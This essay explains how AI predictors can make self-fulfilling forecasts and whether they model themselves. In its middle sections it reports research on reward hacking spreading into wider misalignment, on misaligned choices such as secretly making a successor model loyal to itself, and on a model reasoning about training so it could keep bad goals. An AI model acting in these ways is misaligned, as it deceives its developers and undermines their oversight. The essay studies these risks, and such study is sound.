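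The bit count also depends on the programming language. A forecast of panic is shorter in a language with a built-in command for a bank run. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, conclude that no fact about which model is simpler holds in every language. If a change of language lengthens the shorter program by 20 bits, odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favour become 1,024 to 1 against it. The usual reply is that switching between any two general-purpose languages changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits. Sterkenburg points out that this number can be arbitrarily large, so the reply doesn't settle which of two particular forecasts is simpler.

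### The forecast, the future and the network

Even with an agreed language, "simple" may describe the forecast itself, the future it describes or the network that computes it.

In binary, the founder's oracle needs only one digit after the point to write the forecast 0.5, while 0.1 and 0.9 repeat without end. A preference for short figures would therefore pull the oracle towards 0.5, which is not self-consistent because the founder would then succeed about 42 per cent of the time. In decimal, all three forecasts are equally short, so the preference would not favour any of them.

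The simplicity of a future is harder to measure. "The company closes in March" is a short description, whereas describing a successful company means describing its products, staff and customers. But "the company does well, as companies like it usually do" is also a short description for a reader who knows what companies usually do.

The simplest rule for the network may be to repeat the past success rate of 0.40 and ignore the investors' reaction. A rule that searches for a self-consistent forecast is more complex. It stops at 0.1 if it searches upwards from 0, and at 0.9 if it searches downwards from 1. These two versions are almost equally simple, so simplicity in the network may determine whether the oracle allows for its influence, but it gives almost no indication of whether the founder succeeds. Whether simplicity also favours a network that represents itself is a separate question.

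A simple future can also be uncertain. "A fair coin, tossed a thousand times" is a very short description, but a forecast based on it has an average loss of 0.69 nats per toss, the highest an honest yes-or-no forecast can have. A particular list of 1,000 patternless results takes about 1,000 bits to write down, but anyone who has the list can predict every toss. The laboratory story's writer made a similar distinction while still defending the story, and expected models to favour futures that were easy to compute, even if much in them depended on chance. So a preference for simplicity doesn't restore the original claim that a predictor will steer people towards predictable behaviour.

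### What neural networks prefer

Most modern predictors are neural networks, which have adjustable settings called weights. These networks can fit almost any data. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the training pictures random labels, and standard networks learned the labels almost perfectly. The same networks do well on new pictures when trained on real labels. Many settings of the weights must therefore fit the data, and the training method has to choose among them. For simple linear models, Zhang and colleagues proved that ordinary training in small steps picks the perfect fit with the smallest weights.

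*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping the weights small acts as a very strong preference for short programs. Sterkenburg and colleagues are more cautious. They know of no theorem linking the simplicity of an individual model to accuracy on new cases, and they think the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle. Both works are about the simplicity of the network itself, and neither implies that networks tend to forecast simple futures.

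Marty and colleagues tested their trade-off on pictures of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell whether a digit was below or above five. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue, and its shape was a better but more complicated one. Their theory predicts that networks will rely on colour when examples are few and switch to shape when there are enough to justify the extra complexity. The networks switched in the predicted order. This supports the idea that networks have a simplicity bias and that data override it where they are informative.

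Readers who react to a forecast can magnify a small bias in training. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) studies retraining with a penalty on large values, which engineers commonly add. Suppose a system forecasts how much a share will rise. Good business adds 2 per cent, and buyers who follow the forecast add half the forecast rise. The self-consistent forecast is 4 per cent, but with a penalty one tenth as strong as the penalty for errors, retraining settles at 3.3. If business adds only 0.2 per cent and buyers add 95 per cent of the forecast rise, the self-consistent forecast is still 4 per cent, but retraining with the same penalty settles at 1.3. The share then rises by about 1.5 per cent, so the forecast looks nearly right and hardly anyone would suspect that the bias had removed most of the rise. The paper also shows that, when buyers' response is proportional to the forecast,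 as it is here, an engineer can calculate after two rounds of retraining where the forecast would settle without the penalty.

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tested what language models choose when the evidence favours no answer. They gave three small models from Google and Meta random strings of letters and asked how far each string had been shifted along the alphabet to encode it. The strings had no hidden message, so each of the 26 possible shifts should have received the same probability, about 3.8 per cent. Each model clearly and consistently favoured some shifts over others, and these preferences differed between models.

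This is good evidence that a silent signal leaves a lean in place. It is weaker evidence that the lean is towards simplicity, since a model could prefer a certain shift just because puzzle writers use it often. A model's lean would recur whenever similar questions came up, so one oracle might nudge thousands of founders the same way, while a rival's oracle might nudge its users the other way.

### Models trained on their own outputs

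Self-training experiments show how a model's bias can grow over repeated rounds. Guo and colleagues had two seven-billion-weight language models write 50,000 passages. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those passages, had the copy write the next 50,000, and continued for ten rounds. Across 50 kinds of sentence construction, the rarest quarter kept 32 per cent of its original variety and the most common quarter kept 88 per cent. Irregular English verb forms declined by 43 per cent. Rare ones such as "wrung" gave way to regular ones such as "wringed" by the third round, while "went" mostly survived all ten.

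These results fit a pull towards common and regular language, but one measure did not move steadily towards order. The tendency of sentences with similar meanings to share a similar form rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in the first three rounds, then fell to 0.31. When the researchers started with artificially regular text, it ended at almost the same level, 0.33, as we would expect if the models' own bias determined the end point.

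Filtering weakened the pull. When a larger model graded the passages and only the best 70 per cent went into the next round, irregular verb forms declined by 15 per cent instead of 43. The nearest equivalent for a predictor is to check it against outcomes that its forecasts did not influence, which also brings in outside information.

Repeated self-training doesn't reliably strengthen a particular trait, though. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that even when a trait did grow from round to round, changing the random numbers used in sampling and training generally removed the effect. Models in which a trait grew also tended to collapse into repeated fragments or rows of emoji, which would make them useless as forecasters. The paper warns of an exception when a company keeps updating its model on user feedback that rewards some trait, since the feedback pushes the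 model toward that trait in every round. The two sets of results are compatible, because repeated self-training tends to remove rare forms, but which trait grows may be largely luck.

Forecasters may also learn from one another's published text. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) studied a fixed group of models that train on a shared pool of text, and found that a supplier who writes much of the pool affects the speed of the drift more than its direction. At least in that setting, a company with a dominant predictor would have less control over the common drift than its share of the pool suggests.

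The most consistent lean in this evidence is towards whatever was already common. None of these experiments offered a model a choice between self-fulfilling forecasts, so applying them to the founder is a guess. If the lean does carry over, it would favour forecasts that make the future resemble the past. If most startups in an oracle's training data failed, it would favour a forecast of 0.1, and she would probably fail too. Most banks survive most years, so the same lean would favour a calm forecast for a bank and help to prevent a run.

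This bias is systematic enough to satisfy a weak form of premise 4, whether or not a constant bias counts as a goal. It would do the most harm to people whose prospects are better than the record suggests, such as a founder whose company is unlike the ones that failed.

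## Check whether the predictor is forecasting systems like itself

Even if the founder's investors never read the oracle's answer, many of them could ask their own AI systems whether her company is worth investing in. Some of those systems may run on the same model as the oracle or learn from what it publishes. To forecast her chances, the oracle then has to forecast the advice those systems will give. That advice depends on what they predict the oracle will answer, so the oracle is partly forecasting itself.

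### Stopping the regress

John_Maxwell describes a predictor that models most of the world coarsely and adds detail where a question seems to need it. When its own next forecast matters to the question, it has to model itself in detail, so it simulates a predictor that simulates another predictor, and so on. John_Maxwell calls this a hall of mirrors and points out that a naive program might never answer, which would make it useless but not necessarily dangerous.

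To avoid an endless regress of predictions about predictions, a program can stop after some number of levels, assume how the other systems are likely to answer, or look for an answer that would still be correct once everyone had heard it.

The chain of simulations could stop at some level by accident, as John_Maxwell explains in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*. Suppose the predictor underestimates its own computing power. It simulates a weaker copy of itself, which simulates a still weaker copy, until the weakest one runs out of memory and crashes. The copy just above the crash forecasts a world in which the predictor has given no answer. The next copy up forecasts what happens after that forecast comes out, and so on up to the real predictor.

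In the payment card example, if 90 per cent of shops follow the forecast, with a sharpness of 10, the self-consistent forecasts are 0.06, 0.5 and 0.94. Suppose a crash would make shops slightly wary, so that the card would succeed 45 per cent of the time.

| Depth | Figure this copy expects shops to read | Its own forecast | Chance of success if it announced that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, because of the crash | 0.45 | 0.39 |
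| 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Two more levels bring the forecast to 0.06. No copy searches for a self-consistent forecast, but each level comes closer to one. A predictor that stopped at depth 2 would forecast 0.27, but the card would then succeed only 14 per cent of the time.

If shops took the crash as good news and the card would then succeed 55 per cent of the time, the forecasts would rise from 0.55 to 0.61, 0.73 and 0.86, and continue toward 0.94. Whether the card succeeds would therefore depend on how shops would react to a crash that never happens. For the road in the first section, the forecasts would alternate between 0.9 and 0.1, so the final forecast would depend on whether the predictor had enough memory for an odd or an even number of levels.

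The predictor could also skip the simulation, treat the published forecast as uncertain, and use its past forecasts to estimate what it will announce. Suppose that for cards like this one it has announced 0.94 six times in ten and 0.06 four times in ten, and that both forecasts proved accurate. The average chance of success is then 0.59. But if it announces 0.59, the card succeeds 69 per cent of the time, so the average of the two self-fulfilling forecasts is not itself self-fulfilling.

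A predictor that looks for a self-consistent answer avoids this error. John_Maxwell thinks a predictor could start doing this simply by assuming that its predictions always seem to come true. It would reject any draft that would become false once announced, since a forecaster that is always right would not have given it, and keep revising until the forecast stopped changing. Reflective oracles are self-consistent by definition, but the definition doesn't determine which consistent answer they give, whereas in John_Maxwell's version the first draft usually does.

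### A rough self-description that makes itself true

John_Maxwell also considered a predictor with only a crude picture of itself, such as "this machine has a history of gloomy forecasts that come true". The predictor might well make another gloomy forecast, but this worried John_Maxwell less because nothing would have selected the forecast for being self-fulfilling. A commenter called Bunthut argued against this point, and the argument won a prize John_Maxwell had offered for a clear account of how such a predictor could go wrong.

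In Bunthut's example, the predictor crudely models the metal box on the desk as always giving the self-fulfilling forecast that leads to the most paperclips. The box is the predictor itself. Its owner asks how likely some digital records are to survive for a hundred years. That depends on how carefully the owner protects them, which depends on the box's answer. So the predictor works out which answers would come true and which of those would lead to the most paperclips. An owner who distrusts digital storage buys more paper, and therefore more paperclips, so the box would give the lowest self-fulfilling probability. The predictor gives that probability, and it is correct.

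The predictor's crude picture of itself was accurate because the predictor acted on it, so it never had to simulate itself in detail. Training on the results would produce no error to correct.

This supports premise 4 better than the accidents of a starting point do, because a self-description applies to every question the predictor answers, while a crash or a first draft may push one forecast up and the next one down. If the oracle believed that it always gives the lowest forecast that would come true, it would say 0.1 to the founder and 0.06 for the payment card. The weak point is the origin of such a description, since Bunthut doesn't explain why a predictor would come to link its own forecasts with paperclips.

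Hubinger and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a model identifies the text it is predicting as its own. Chatbots produce text one piece at a time and take their earlier output as input, so this could happen to a model that is better at recognizing its own writing than at imitating people's. Hubinger and colleagues point out that essentially any output is then a valid prediction. In the terms used here, the reaction curve lies along the diagonal and every forecast is self-consistent.

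They had an older model, GPT-3.5, write an article on the future of AI, and it ended by attributing the article to "an AI writer". When the credit line came at the start, the model filled in the name Sophia. They caution that this version had been trained further to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI. They expect companies to fix the problem of a model predicting itself, since a model that merely predicts whatever it is about to say is useless. They worry more about a chain in which one predictor forecasts another, which forecasts another, until the last one forecasts an AI agent with goals. The first predictor's answer would then be a guess at what that agent would write.

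### The dispute over self-models

John_Maxwell's dualist predictor treats itself as just another object in the world. Evan Hubinger objected that a simple model would use a single copy of its information both to forecast and to describe itself.

John_Maxwell asked why there would be two copies to merge, since the data rarely describe the program that learns from them. A predictor would have to learn about itself by observation, as a neuroscientist learns about brains. Hubinger replied that the length to minimize is the model's. Engineers train every part of a language model such as GPT-2, so its weights store how it makes predictions. If the training data contain enough about the model that it also has to represent itself, the weights hold the same information twice.

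To John_Maxwell this meant only that a predictor might find itself unusually easy to model, just as someone may assume a stapler works like other staplers without thinking they are all the same stapler. John_Maxwell also suggested hiding some of a model's weights and asking it to work them out from the others, which it would fail to do even though the question is about itself. Hubinger answered that a model needn't understand its weights to understand how it makes predictions, just as people know themselves well without knowing much about their brains. Hubinger added that the comparison with neuroscientists was not comforting, since neuroscientists are agents with aims of their own. The two did not agree.

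The strength of Hubinger's argument depends largely on how detailed the self-description has to be. If describing the model's answers takes thousands of bits, a short note identifying the described machine with the model itself takes far fewer bits than a second copy, and a simplicity bias would strongly favour sharing one description. If the data support only a sentence such as "its forecasts usually come true", sharing shortens the description very little. The argument should therefore get stronger as the training text contains more about the model. But sharing also runs into the regress, because a network that uses all its layers to make one forecast cannot run all of itself as a step within that forecast. It would need an abridged version, which is again a second and cruder description.

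### Two predictors that read each other

A predictor that never considers itself can still reach a self-fulfilling forecast by considering a similar system. The two websites that publish forecasts of the founder's chances reach one this way, step by step and in public. John_Maxwell explains in the comments under the follow-up post how the same thing could happen inside one predictor before anyone publishes a forecast.

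Suppose predictor A has good evidence that predictor B is accurate, and someone important is about to ask B for a forecast and act on it. A makes its own forecasts by drafting a story of what will happen and revising it to make it more plausible. A story in which B is wrong is implausible, given B's record, so A changes B's imagined forecast to match the events. But the person would react differently to the new forecast, so A has to change the events too. When the forecast and events agree, the revisions stop, and A has found a self-fulfilling forecast for B without considering the effects of its own forecast.

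While writing this out, John_Maxwell came to doubt that it would always work, because improving one half of the story may make the other worse. But a story whose halves agree is among the most plausible, so a good enough search will tend to find one. John_Maxwell's example is beam search, which keeps many partial texts at once and drops the least probable. If a million candidate stories differ in what B forecasts, the search drops those in which B proves wrong and keeps the self-fulfilling ones.

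Ranking stories by probability can also bring back the preference for predictable futures that retraining lacks. Suppose B is advising Bob about Alice, and A assigns equal probability to B forecasting a 0.95 or a 0.2 chance that she denounces him. If B forecasts 0.95, the likelier ending is the denunciation, with a probability of 0.95. If B forecasts 0.2, the likelier ending is peace, with a probability of 0.8. A search that keeps only the most probable story therefore predicts the denunciation. The preference comes from how the search picks a story, so it can appear even if nobody trained A to seek a low loss. A predictor that reported all the surviving stories with their probabilities would not have this preference.

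Now let B forecast in the same way, so that each predictor expects readers to follow the other. A announces *a* = *g*(*b*) and B announces *b* = *g*(*a*). If a higher forecast never makes the event less likely, the two forecasts must be equal. If *a* were larger than *b*, then *g*(*a*) would be at least as large as *g*(*b*), so *b* would be at least as large as *a*, a contradiction. So *a* = *b* = *g*(*a*), and both forecasts are self-consistent even though each predictor attributes the effect on readers to the other. For the payment card, their shared forecast would be 0.06, 0.5 or 0.94.

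On the road, where a higher forecast makes a jam less likely, predictors A and B could settle on different forecasts. If A predicts 0.9 because it expects drivers to read B's 0.1, and B predicts 0.1 because it expects them to read A's 0.9, neither has a reason to revise. But if drivers read both forecasts and average them to 0.5, the road jams half the time, and both predictors are off by 40 percentage points.

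### How well language models predict themselves

If a language model used the same mechanism to forecast and to describe itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than an equally informed outsider does. Most tests of this use chatbots and agents, which companies have trained extensively after pre-training, so the results are only indirect evidence about a pure predictor.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested twelve configurations of models from six laboratories, including some models both with and without reasoning. They measured behaviors such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, separately for each academic subject. They then asked each model to estimate those rates and calculated the correlation between the estimates and the measurements, which is 1 for a perfect match in pattern and 0 for none.

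When a model saw only a description of the situation, the correlation was 0.04. One large model put its rate of caving in at 0 per cent for every subject. Showing a model the exact questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking it the same questions about capable AI agents in general gave 0.28. The other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model's behaviour even better, at 0.35. The largest models were no better at identifying their own tendencies. The one reliable effect of asking a model about itself was that it gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour than it did for a generic agent.

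So these models contain a passable theory of AI assistants in general but very little information about themselves in particular, which is close to what John_Maxwell expected. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The training improved the models' predictions of that behaviour but also changed it, so each model's predictions partly described the model as it was before the training. Such a self-forecast also has a reaction curve, because correcting the forecast changes the behaviour it predicts.

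Other results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports on two models of about eight billion weights, each trained to predict both its own behaviour and the other's. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in models that don't write out their reasoning.

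According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and it predicted them better than a second model trained on the same data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another group's reply that models are generally best at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model is most similar to itself.

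If that reply is right, it weakens the case for self-recognition and strengthens the case for mutual prediction. A predictor among copies and near-copies of itself would forecast them well even if it didn't recognize them. Two predictors are most likely to settle on the same self-fulfilling answer when they forecast each other well.

### What the training text teaches a model about AI

Pre-training text is full of stories, news and research about AI systems, and a model that describes itself by a general theory of AI could have learned that theory there. This text is a more plausible source than Bunthut's paperclips for a rough self-description that is biased in one direction.

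In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues varied this text in a controlled experiment. They trained four language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions. One action was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the model's makers and users would want, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to itself. The artificial documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not those in a second set.

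| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered (per cent) | Misaligned choices, other situations (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9 | 6 |

These four models had only learned to predict text, so this evidence comes closest to testing a pure predictor. When a model chose between two actions, it was in effect forecasting what an AI assistant would do, and its forecasts followed the descriptions. Adding good examples changed the forecasts far more than removing the bad ones. The bad examples had a small effect that did not extend to new situations.

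The effects shrank but persisted when Tice and colleagues trained the models further as chatbots. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. The models are small, and choosing a written option is much easier than carrying it out, so the experiment measures expectations better than conduct.

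A published forecast that AI systems will deceive their makers is therefore performative in a way that Merton's rumour was not, because the next generation of models will be trained on it. One article adds almost nothing to billions of training documents. The whole body of writing about AI appears to matter more, since removing most of it from the training data cut misaligned choices by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other.

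Training text also seems to affect how agents interpret their own conduct. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes 2025 work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating on its training tasks. Models that learned to cheat became misaligned in other ways too, and the misbehaviour persisted in agent tasks after standard safety training. Documents in the style of pre-training text, written to break the association between such cheating and bad character, removed the wider misbehaviour. The same source cites Hubinger's worry that the problem could get far worse when models start to class themselves as superhuman AI, because the training text portrays such systems much more darkly.

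The corresponding danger for a very capable predictor is that it takes its description of itself from science fiction. An operator can check for this by asking the same questions with different descriptions of the forecaster in the prompt, such as gloomy or cheerful. If changing the description changes its forecasts for startups and bank runs but not for comets, that description is probably determining which self-fulfilling forecast it chooses.

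### A model that reasons about its own training

Højmark and Newman (2026) reported a more explicit kind of self-modelling in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. While reading records of the language model GLM-5.3 in standard tests, they noticed that it occasionally reasoned that engineers might train later models on its present behaviour. In some cases it reasoned that a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely later, and took that into account. The tests did not mention training, and nobody had tried to provoke the reasoning.

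The model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals. Their best guess is that the habit came from reinforcement learning, in which some models learn to reason about how the engineers will reward them. This is evidence about agents, since pre-training doesn't reward that habit.

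For predictors, the finding matters mainly because it shows an ability. A model that can trace how its actions affect its successors could also trace how its forecasts affect the data it will be retrained on. Whether it would use that ability to steer the data depends on whether it aims at anything beyond its current forecast.

Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, links the finding to pre-training text and proposes that laboratories remove details of particular training environments, tests and monitoring methods from that text. Cam, whose group Geodesic ran the experiment with the four models, notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 has also reasoned in detail about how a specific training algorithm strengthens behaviour. Cam admits that the proposal is based largely on intuition and conceptual argument, and Geodesic is now running experiments on it.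 Even if removing those details works, a predictor could still infer a good deal about its training from ordinary machine learning textbooks.

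## Compare the predictor with a person who decides by believing

The box in Bunthut's example outputs the answer it predicts it will output, which makes the prediction correct. Some philosophers think people decide in much the same way. They hold that intending to do something is at least partly believing that you will do it, and that this belief helps make itself true. If so, a predictor that gives one of several self-fulfilling forecasts has much in common with a person making a decision.

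### Intention as a kind of belief

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe observed that "I am going to be sick" is usually a prediction, while "I am going to take a walk" usually expresses an intention. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* explains that telling the two apart is an early problem in her book.

Anscombe distinguishes intentions from predictions partly by where the mistake lies when they don't match what happens. She imagines a man shopping from his wife's list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. An intention is like the shopping list, and a prediction is like the detective's record.

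By this test, retraining puts the founder's oracle in the role of a detective. When the oracle announces a 0.4 chance of success and only 31 per cent of such startups succeed, retraining changes the forecast. No step in the procedure is meant to raise the success rate to 40 per cent.

Anscombe also held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without observing themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this idea led others to look for the essence of intention in belief. H. P. Grice, another British philosopher, pointed out that it is odd to say "I intend to go, but I might not". This is easy to explain if intending to go includes believing that you will.

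Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, points out that the view would also explain how people plan, which is harder to explain if intentions don't involve beliefs. Someone who intends to be at the station at six can ask a friend to meet her there because she believes she will be there. It would be irrational for her to also intend to be in another town at six, since she can't consistently believe she will be in both places.

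### Velleman's freedom to believe

The philosopher David Velleman developed the view in detail in *Practical Reflection* and the article "Epistemic Freedom", both from 1989. He argued that an intention is an expectation that makes itself true, comes from a desire for it to come true, and represents itself as having both these features.

Suppose a woman is wondering what to have for lunch and comes to expect that she will have soup. Velleman thinks people have a general desire to know what they are doing. If she ordered salad, she would surprise herself, so this desire pushes her towards the soup. She orders it, and her expectation proves correct.

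The definition mentions desire because some self-fulfilling beliefs are not intentions. Holton's example is an insomniac who believes he will not sleep and realizes that this belief keeps him awake. He doesn't intend to stay awake. If he held the belief because he wanted to stay awake, it would be much more plausible to say that he intended to.

Before she decides, the woman at lunch can correctly think either "I will have soup" or "I will have salad". The two thoughts contradict each other, yet she will be right whichever she settles on, as Holton explains in *Free Will XV*. Velleman calls this permission to believe either one epistemic freedom. Even if the past already determines what she will eat, she would make no mistake by expecting either dish. Velleman thinks the future seems open to people who are deciding because they confuse this freedom to believe with an openness in the future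 itself.

Heitzig's oracle is in a similar position, because 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all correct answers to the founder if it gives them. The comparison is less exact when it comes to how the choice is made. Velleman holds that the thing to do is whatever the person would find most intelligible. Having soup makes sense to the woman partly because she is cold and likes soup.

Velleman's agent is closer to a predictor than the agents in most theories of action, because she is moved by a wish to understand herself. An oracle with a similar wish would give the forecast that best fitted its picture of itself. But if it had no likes or dislikes, it would have only its past forecasts to fit, and Bunthut's box shows that this could be enough to make it systematically favor some forecasts over others. Ordinary training to predict does not obviously create such a wish.

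*Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* criticizes accounts like Velleman's and instead traces the sense of openness to the agent's ignorance of how she will decide. A predictor also lacks its answer while it is computing it, as John_Maxwell pointed out about the Predict-O-Matic. But a pocket calculator also lacks its answer halfway through a long division, so this kind of ignorance can't be enough to make a system a decider.

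### Intending without believing, and believing without intending

The American philosopher Donald Davidson objected that people can intend to do things they don't believe they will do. For example, a man may try to make ten carbon copies at once while doubting that the pressure of his writing will reach the last sheet. If he succeeds, he made all ten copies intentionally.

One reply from defenders of the belief view, including Velleman, is that the man intended only to try. But then it is unclear why he would feel he had failed to do what he intended if the tenth copy came out blank. The reply also fits badly with a case from Michael Bratman, an American philosopher of planning. Someone intends to post some bills on the way to work but knows he is forgetful, so he may not even believe that he will try.

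Others reply that making copies is a process, and the man can know he is engaged in it without knowing how it will end. The philosopher Kieran Setiya suggests that belief comes in degrees, and that in forming an intention a person becomes more confident than he would otherwise be. The man might have given the tenth copy a 0.2 chance before deciding to press hard and a 0.6 chance afterwards. Setiya's reply makes it easier to compare the man with a predictor, because forecasts are also degrees of belief.

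In *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Clark takes a position between the two camps. He argues that a person who intends to do something always believes they will do it, but that the intention is not even partly that belief. If Clark is right, a predictor could have the belief that goes with a decision without having made the decision.

Bratman's main criticism of Velleman concerns the general desire for self-knowledge. If this desire makes people want to do whatever they expect to do, then expectations they dread should move them just as strongly. Someone who expects to trip on a step, or to mispronounce a word, would feel a pull to do it. Velleman can answer that these expectations are not intentions, because the person doesn't want them to come true, but the pull would be there whatever we call them. A better reply might be that the wish to stay upright easily outweighs the wish to avoid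 surprising oneself.

Whether or not it succeeds against Velleman, Bratman's criticism describes the audience of a forecast rather well. Depositors respond to a forecast that their bank will fail although almost none of them wants it to, and the forecaster need not want it either. An oracle that allows for its influence and gives the founder a forecast of 0.1 meets two of Velleman's conditions, because its forecast makes itself true and the oracle represents it as doing so. Unless the oracle also wants her company to fail, it is like the insomniac.

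### Believing ahead of the evidence

Grice had a different objection to treating intention as belief. People normally need evidence to believe something about the future, but the woman at lunch had no evidence that she would have soup until she decided to have it. If deciding were a way of forming beliefs, Grice wrote, it would be "a case of licensed wishful thinking". He thought people instead infer what they will do from the state of their will and what they know of their abilities.

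The philosopher Rae Langton made a similar objection, that Velleman turns intention into a kind of faith. Holton illustrates it with a box containing a card that is whatever colour you believe it to be. Probably no one could form a belief about the card's colour just because the belief would be true. Even someone who could might be doing something wrong, since beliefs are supposed to fit the world and this one would change the card to match it.

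Velleman replies that evidence needn't come before the belief. It is enough to know that once one has the belief, it will be true and one will have sufficient evidence for it. Langton's cases seem to meet this condition too, so critics say it permits too much. Setiya argues that intentions escape the usual demand for evidence because people know how to do what they intend. The woman knows how to order soup, but nobody knows how to change the colour of a card by thinking about it.

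An oracle that knows the reaction curve has one advantage over Langton's believer because it has evidence before it answers, although that evidence favours neither 0.1 nor 0.9. It can print either figure without persuading itself of anything.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves described an extreme case in 2013. Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, working up the courage to jump across. Confidence helps him so much that his chance of landing safely equals his degree of belief that he will. If he is 70 per cent confident, his chance is 70 per cent. His reaction curve lies along the diagonal, so every level of confidence is self-consistent.

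Greaves examined theories that treat choosing a degree of belief like choosing an action, with accuracy as the payoff. Suppose Bob picks the belief with the lowest average loss, counting the belief's effect on the jump.

| Bob's confidence | His chance of landing safely | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

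Bob should then be certain, but being certain he will land is no more accurate than being certain he will fall. On another theory, he compares beliefs while holding his chance of success at its current value, adjusts his belief, and repeats until nothing changes. If he starts at 0.7, his chance is 0.7 and no other belief would fit it better, so he stays there, as he would at any other starting point. Retraining makes essentially the same calculation.

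Neither theory requires Bob to believe that he will make the jump. The obvious reason to believe it is that he wants to live, which has nothing to do with accuracy.

### Fixed-point decision theory

In 2023 Demski described a decision theory that gives this wish a formal role. Demski credits much of it to Scott Garrabrant, who named it fixed-point decision theory, and Sam Eisenstat.

In standard decision theory, an agent starts with a probability for each thing that might happen. In this theory, it starts with a function *b*, which takes any complete set of probabilities *p* and returns the probabilities that would be correct if the agent adopted *p*. If the agent's beliefs don't affect the world, *b* returns the same probabilities for every *p*. The function resembles a reaction curve, except that it represents the agent's own view of how the world responds to its beliefs. Two rules determine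 what the agent believes.

1. The epistemic constraint requires a self-consistent belief, so that *b*(*p*) = *p*.
2. The instrumental constraint requires the agent to adopt, among the self-consistent beliefs, the one under which it expects the best outcome by its own preferences.

As with reaction curves, *b* must be continuous to guarantee a self-consistent belief. For example, *b* is discontinuous for the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below one half", and no belief about that sentence can be correct.

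Suppose the founder applies the theory to her startup, with Heitzig's curve now describing how investors respond to her own confidence. The epistemic constraint leaves three possible beliefs, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and she adopts 0.9 because she wants to succeed. A speculator who bet against the company, and whose confidence moved investors in the same way, would adopt 0.1. Neither would choose 0.8, because the expected value of a yes-or-no outcome rises or falls steadily with its probability. For someone who doesn't care whether the company succeeds, all three beliefs have the same value, so the instrumental constraint doesn't favor any of them.

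A bare predictor can be in this last position. Its task includes the epistemic constraint, but it can't apply the instrumental one because it has no preference between success and failure. Something still determines which forecast it gives, such as its starting point or inductive bias, but that need not be a ranking of outcomes.

The epistemic constraint also prevents a predictor from accepting one false belief to gain accuracy on other facts, which accuracy alone would allow. In another of Greaves's cases, Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague is an embezzler. The colleague predicts people's beliefs very reliably, and the more convinced he expects Charlie to be, the more likely he is to have scrambled the office files. If she is certain of his guilt and he has scrambled the files, she can do no better than 50-50 on each fact in them, which gives a squared penalty of 0.25 per fact.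 If she were certain of his innocence, she would incur a penalty of 1 for that error but could trust the files completely. With five or more facts in the files, the false belief would score better. Demski's theory rules out that belief because the colleague is guilty whatever Charlie believes, which makes believing in his innocence not self-consistent.

### Actions that listen to beliefs

Demski then goes further and proposes, in a view close to Velleman's, that an agent's beliefs could also control its actions. Suppose engineers wire a robot's motor to the robot's own probability that the motor will run, so that the motor runs when the robot becomes confident that it will. The robot needs no separate list of possible actions, since an action is just a part of the world that responds to its beliefs. If the robot wants the motor to run, the instrumental constraint leads it to believe that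 the motor will run.

The robot would have to learn which parts of the world respond to it, which is difficult because it sees only whether the motor ran, never the probability that a belief produced. Demski supposes that the robot holds several hypotheses about *b*, blends them by weight, and settles on a belief that is self-consistent for the blend. After the result, hypotheses that pulled the belief towards what happened gain weight, and those that pulled it the other way lose weight.

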